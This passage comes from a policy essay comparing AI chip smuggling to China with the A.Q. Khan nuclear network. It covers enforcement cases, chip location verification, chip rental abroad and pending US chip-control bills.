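The sellers' knowledge varies as much as it did in the Khan case. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and The Wire China found no sign in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Still, Lenovo agreed to sell about $160 million of chips to a company with almost no assets. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. In the New York case, prosecutors say senior people at the manufacturer ran the scheme and deceived its compliance staff. This alleged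 conduct is closer to that of Van Doorne, the Dutch firm whose managers worked out that their steel tubes were for centrifuges and sold them anyway.

American law deals with such sellers better than the Dutch law that let Van Doorne go free, because a restricted AI chip is on the control list whatever the buyer wants it for. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what later owners do unless they knew that a reseller planned to divert the chips. But a seller who sees warning signs must ask questions, and can't escape that duty by avoiding the answers. Chips often pass from a large distributor to one of many small resellers, so the company with the best compliance department may never deal with the final buyer.

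The comparison is weakest on enforcement resources. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals, more than twice what the bureau spends on enforcement in a year. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be underfunded. The bureau has also lost many staff since the start of 2025, according to The Wire China.

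Gaps in the law and decisions to wait did more to prolong the Khan network than a shortage of inspectors did. BIS has the legal powers that the British lacked when Pakistan ordered its first inverters, but it can't check most US exports. In Operation Gatekeeper it needed a tip from a member of the public, even though it had seized one of Hsu's shipments three months earlier.

### What has no counterpart

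Nobody in the known chip cases resembles Khan. He offered Libya a complete enrichment plant, with drawings, training and eventually a bomb design, while the chip smugglers just sell hardware. Grunewald describes many of them as opportunists, such as traders in other goods who notice how profitable chips are. Their Chinese customers don't need technical training because they already employ people who can build data centres and train models.

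The Southeast Asian company in the New York case may have been a kind of hub. Its alleged purchases were worth 25 times what Libya is thought to have paid Khan. Removing a company like that would stop a lot of chips for a while. But other people were smuggling chips through different firms at the same time, and they didn't depend on that company for designs or expertise. In October 2026, officials arrested a California business owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

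Chip smugglers also buy finished products, whereas Khan's network had to find workshops to make its parts. Hsu could order from Lenovo's existing stock, and the New York defendants allegedly used a manufacturer's normal sales process. Buying finished products makes the smuggling much simpler and leaves no half-finished goods in a workshop for investigators to discover.

It also changes what smugglers have to lie about. Scomi's staff in Malaysia could believe they were making parts for the oil industry. Lenovo knew what it was selling, so Hsu needed to lie only about who would receive it. An honest seller of AI chips therefore knows from the start that the product is sensitive.

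The evidence in these two cases also does not show a state purchasing office like the one Pakistan ran for Khan. The buyers prosecutors describe are companies and brokers. The Chinese government may approve of the trade, or benefit from it, without organising it.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The legality of these arrangements was unclear for years. In May 2026 BIS (2026) said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop existing activities, whereas Morrison Foerster considers the claims in the November rule about the legality of some earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls through remote access. It requires a licence to supply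 chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the service, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. If they do, the rule could increase demand for smuggled chips, because developers would need chips in China for training.

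## Which lessons from the nuclear case hold for AI hardware?

People who want to control AI the way governments control nuclear technology usually start with the chips, because chips are physical objects that somebody can count, track and refuse to sell. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium. States that secured uranium could make rules and negotiate treaties about it, and chips might give governments similar leverage. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and build location checks into the chips.

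Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies. He proposes a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that state's regulation of AI. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would make random checks.

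An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a machine that does the hard work of turning a common material into a valuable one. Libya had plenty of uranium ore concentrate but never came near a bomb, because it couldn't enrich the uranium. A trained AI model is more like the weapon designs on the Tinners' computers, since anyone who gets the file can copy it. Controls on chips therefore have to work before the training is finished.

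Hendrycks and colleagues also have a different target from American policy. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For great powers they rely mainly on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. The American controls mostly target China, which has far more engineers, money and factories than any of Khan's customers had, so an argument that works for a small state may not work for China.

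### Leaks, better algorithms and Chinese chips

Cold War export controls are a less encouraging precedent than the nuclear case. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, which covered industrial goods and computers as well as weapons. Firms in member countries wanted to sell many of these goods to the bloc, and some did. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. AI chips have many ordinary customers, and in that way they are more like those goods than like centrifuges.

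Better algorithms are a harder problem for the analogy. Physics sets a minimum amount of work for separating a bomb's worth of uranium, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training an AI model of a given ability. Developers keep reducing the computing required, so the same smuggled chips can produce a better model each year. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less worthwhile if algorithms improved significantly, if developers could spread training over many sites, or if extra computing stopped producing better models. Algorithms have improved a lot since he wrote. But the same improvements also help whoever has the most chips, so everyone needs less computing for a given ability, and the gap between countries doesn't necessarily close.

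China can also make its own chips. Huawei, for example, designs AI processors there, and every sale that Washington refuses gives such companies a potential customer. American officials took a similar risk when they pushed Pakistan to make more of its own parts. Because China, unlike Pakistan, is not short of engineers, it would lose less by making its own chips and could learn faster.

### Centrifuges and chips compared

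| | Gas centrifuges | AI chips | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | At least six for each dual-use item | One to three at many steps | Controls |
| Substitutes | A small, competent team can build a basic machine | Require an advanced chip industry | Controls, but less so against China |
| Quantity | About 1,000 P-2s for one bomb a year | About 29,000 H100s for one very large training run | Controls |
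| Ageing | Iran still ran an early 1970s design in 2007 | Newer models soon do far more per watt | Mostly controls |
| Remote use | None | Customers can rent chips abroad | Mostly the buyer |
| Power | About 160 kilowatts for a small bomb plant | About 40 megawatts for the same training run | Controls, but hardly against China |
| Commercial demand | Limited for centrifuges, large for some parts | Very large | The buyer |

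The figure of 29,000 chips is a rough estimate. According to Belfield, a training run in 2024 would have been the largest to date if it used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

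At the $50,000 per chip that one smuggler charged, 29,000 chips would cost nearly $1.5 billion, about fifteen times what Libya is thought to have paid Khan. Few states could spend that much in secret. But 29,000 is only about a fifth of the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale could supply a very large training run if one developer obtained enough of the chips.

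A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, and a buyer with half of it has no weapon until the rest arrives. AI training also differs in this respect, because half the chips can train a smaller model, or the same one in twice the time. Every seizure of chips therefore reduces the buyer's computing power, but the buyer can immediately use the chips that get through.

A large AI cluster uses far more electricity than a small centrifuge plant. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the 29,000 chips would need about 40 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 would need 140. At 160 watts per square metre, the cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant that Kemp describes would use 160 kilowatts if it covered 1,000 square metres, about the same as just over a hundred H100s. Nearly all of a data centre's electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to release outside.

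A small state could hardly hide a 40-megawatt site. But a large data centre in China is legal, so its operator has no need to hide it. The heat it gives off shows that many computers are running there, but not whether they contain smuggled chips.

Chips also go out of date much faster than centrifuges. Belfield expects that the largest training run of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts and computing power equal to tens of millions of H100s. That is at most 500 watts for each H100's worth of computing, about a third of what a real H100 needs, so his forecast depends on chips at least three times as efficient. A buyer who wants to keep up has to go back to the smugglers every few years, risking detection each time. Officials also have to keep revising their performance limits. Old chips still work, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to verify that owners take obsolete ones out of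 use.

Renting chips abroad lets a buyer avoid smuggling, but makes it dependent on the data centre's operator. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer, and the Malaysian government can let inspectors in. Nobody could switch off Iran's P-1 centrifuges from abroad. However, a customer who is cut off keeps any model it has already trained and copied out.

Commercial demand is the covert buyer's clearest advantage. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in a single recent quarter from selling less advanced chips in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In 1978, British officials worried that licensing inverters would mean too many decisions about ordinary customers. There are many more lawful orders for chips, so a false one is easier to hide, and a company with this much revenue at stake has good reason to lobby against tight limits.

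### Checking where a chip is

Nuclear controls could not track a machine after it left the factory. IAEA cameras could monitor nuclear material, but only at sites that a state had opened to inspectors. Once a centrifuge part had gone through Dubai, investigators depended on informants and paperwork. An AI chip, by contrast, can itself provide evidence of its location.

Avellar and Grunewald explain how this works. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies using a secret key that no other chip has, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away.

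If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of that server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A slow reply proves much less. The chip may be in China, or the network may be busy. Smugglers can also slow the replies by sending them on a detour. If the people running the check have assumed ordinary internet delays, a fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone could also take over a landmark server and falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a register of where each chip should be, and many landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

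Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a particular building.

The check would have been very useful in the New York server case, because a replica without a working chip can't produce the right reply. The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the value of Alan Hsu's second order from Lenovo.

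But a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected, so the check can't track it through ports and warehouses, where much of the smuggling happens. If a chip stops replying, it may be broken, switched off or smuggled into China, and someone has to go and find out which. The check also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a local bank or a Chinese AI developer is renting it.

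For some of these cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cruder test. Officials would choose serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. If a tenth of a large customer's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one of the missing chips about 96 percent of the time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 percent a year in one American study, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much.

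Neither test detects unregistered chips, just as the IAEA's checks on declared sites missed Iraq's secret programme. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same comparison and want location checks to be only one part of a wider system.

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require such checks itself. Neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers 100,000 chips and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The requirement would not have applied to Hsu, whose company was in Texas.

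### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making some form of checking compulsory. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's vote was unanimous, but the bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

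Its supporters want to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and needed only his approval. The final text had not yet come out, so the details could change.

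The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Besides location signals, Commerce could choose inspections or company attestations, among other options, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is a company's signed statement, much like the end-user certificates that the Khan network falsified. If Commerce chose attestations alone, the Act would add little to what nuclear exporters had in the 1970s.

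Inspections could be weak too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is good because replicas like those in the New York case take time to set up.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to create work for ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

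The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests Foster is right.

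### Which lessons carry over

Khan's buyers sought out goods that the control lists left out. Pakistan built much of its centrifuge plant from ordinary industrial parts, but nobody can assemble an advanced AI chip that way, so the lesson is weaker for finished chips. It applies better to chipmaking equipment. Another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of this equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Servicing matters because a factory that bought its machines before a ban still has to maintain them. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission.

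The lesson about weak jurisdictions holds, as the routes through Southeast Asia show, but smugglers also operate in supplier countries. Khan's network bought and manufactured inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Hsu bought his chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act's main requirement covers chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. A smuggler could evade it by pretending that a sale is domestic, unless manufacturers put the same security mechanism on every chip they sell.

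Buyers still benefit from sellers' ignorance, though sellers are now ignorant only of who will get the product. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company records for hidden owners. This can expose a shell company before a sale, but not a real company that later resells the chips. Location checks would help with such resales and make it harder for a manufacturer to say it didn't know. Nvidia had disputed that large-scale smuggling made sense, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

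Infiltration did more against the Khan network than any single seizure could have, because the network had a centre. In the chip trade, an informant would usually expose only one chain of traders. The best targets are probably the few companies that buy in huge quantities, such as the Southeast Asian buyer in the New York case. Nvidia is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence, which may notice patterns across many orders that a single reseller could not.

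Investigators have less reason to wait than they had with Khan. Libya's P-2 parts were still in their boxes when it gave them up. But a smuggled chip can start training a model as soon as someone installs it, and seizing the chip a year later doesn't undo the training.

Political priorities can override enforcement at least as easily for chips as they did for centrifuges. During the war in Afghanistan, the United States gave Pakistan aid despite its nuclear purchases but kept trying to block them. With chips, it has loosened the controls, for example by allowing licensed sales of H200s to China. Money also plays a larger part. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have an earlier chip bill removed from the defence package. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill.

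The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit the president's freedom to make such exceptions. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Pressler Amendment was also meant to restrict presidents' freedom, in that case to give aid to Pakistan, but for years they kept signing the certificates it required. A flat ban would be harder to avoid in this way, but the administration would still decide how hard to look for smugglers.

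The lesson about delay carries over best. Delay worked in Iraq and Libya because a war followed in Iraq and a change of policy in Libya, but it did not work in Pakistan. China is unlikely to give up AI as Libya gave up its centrifuges, so a delay there can at most give others a temporary lead or time to agree on rules. Belfield thinks international institutions for AI could take years or decades to build. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the methods for checking chip exports could later help monitor an agreement on AI, which is a good reason to test them now. But if both bills became law on the same day and Commerce took the full year it is allowed, the new checks would have been in force for only six months when the minimum ban on Blackwell sales ended.
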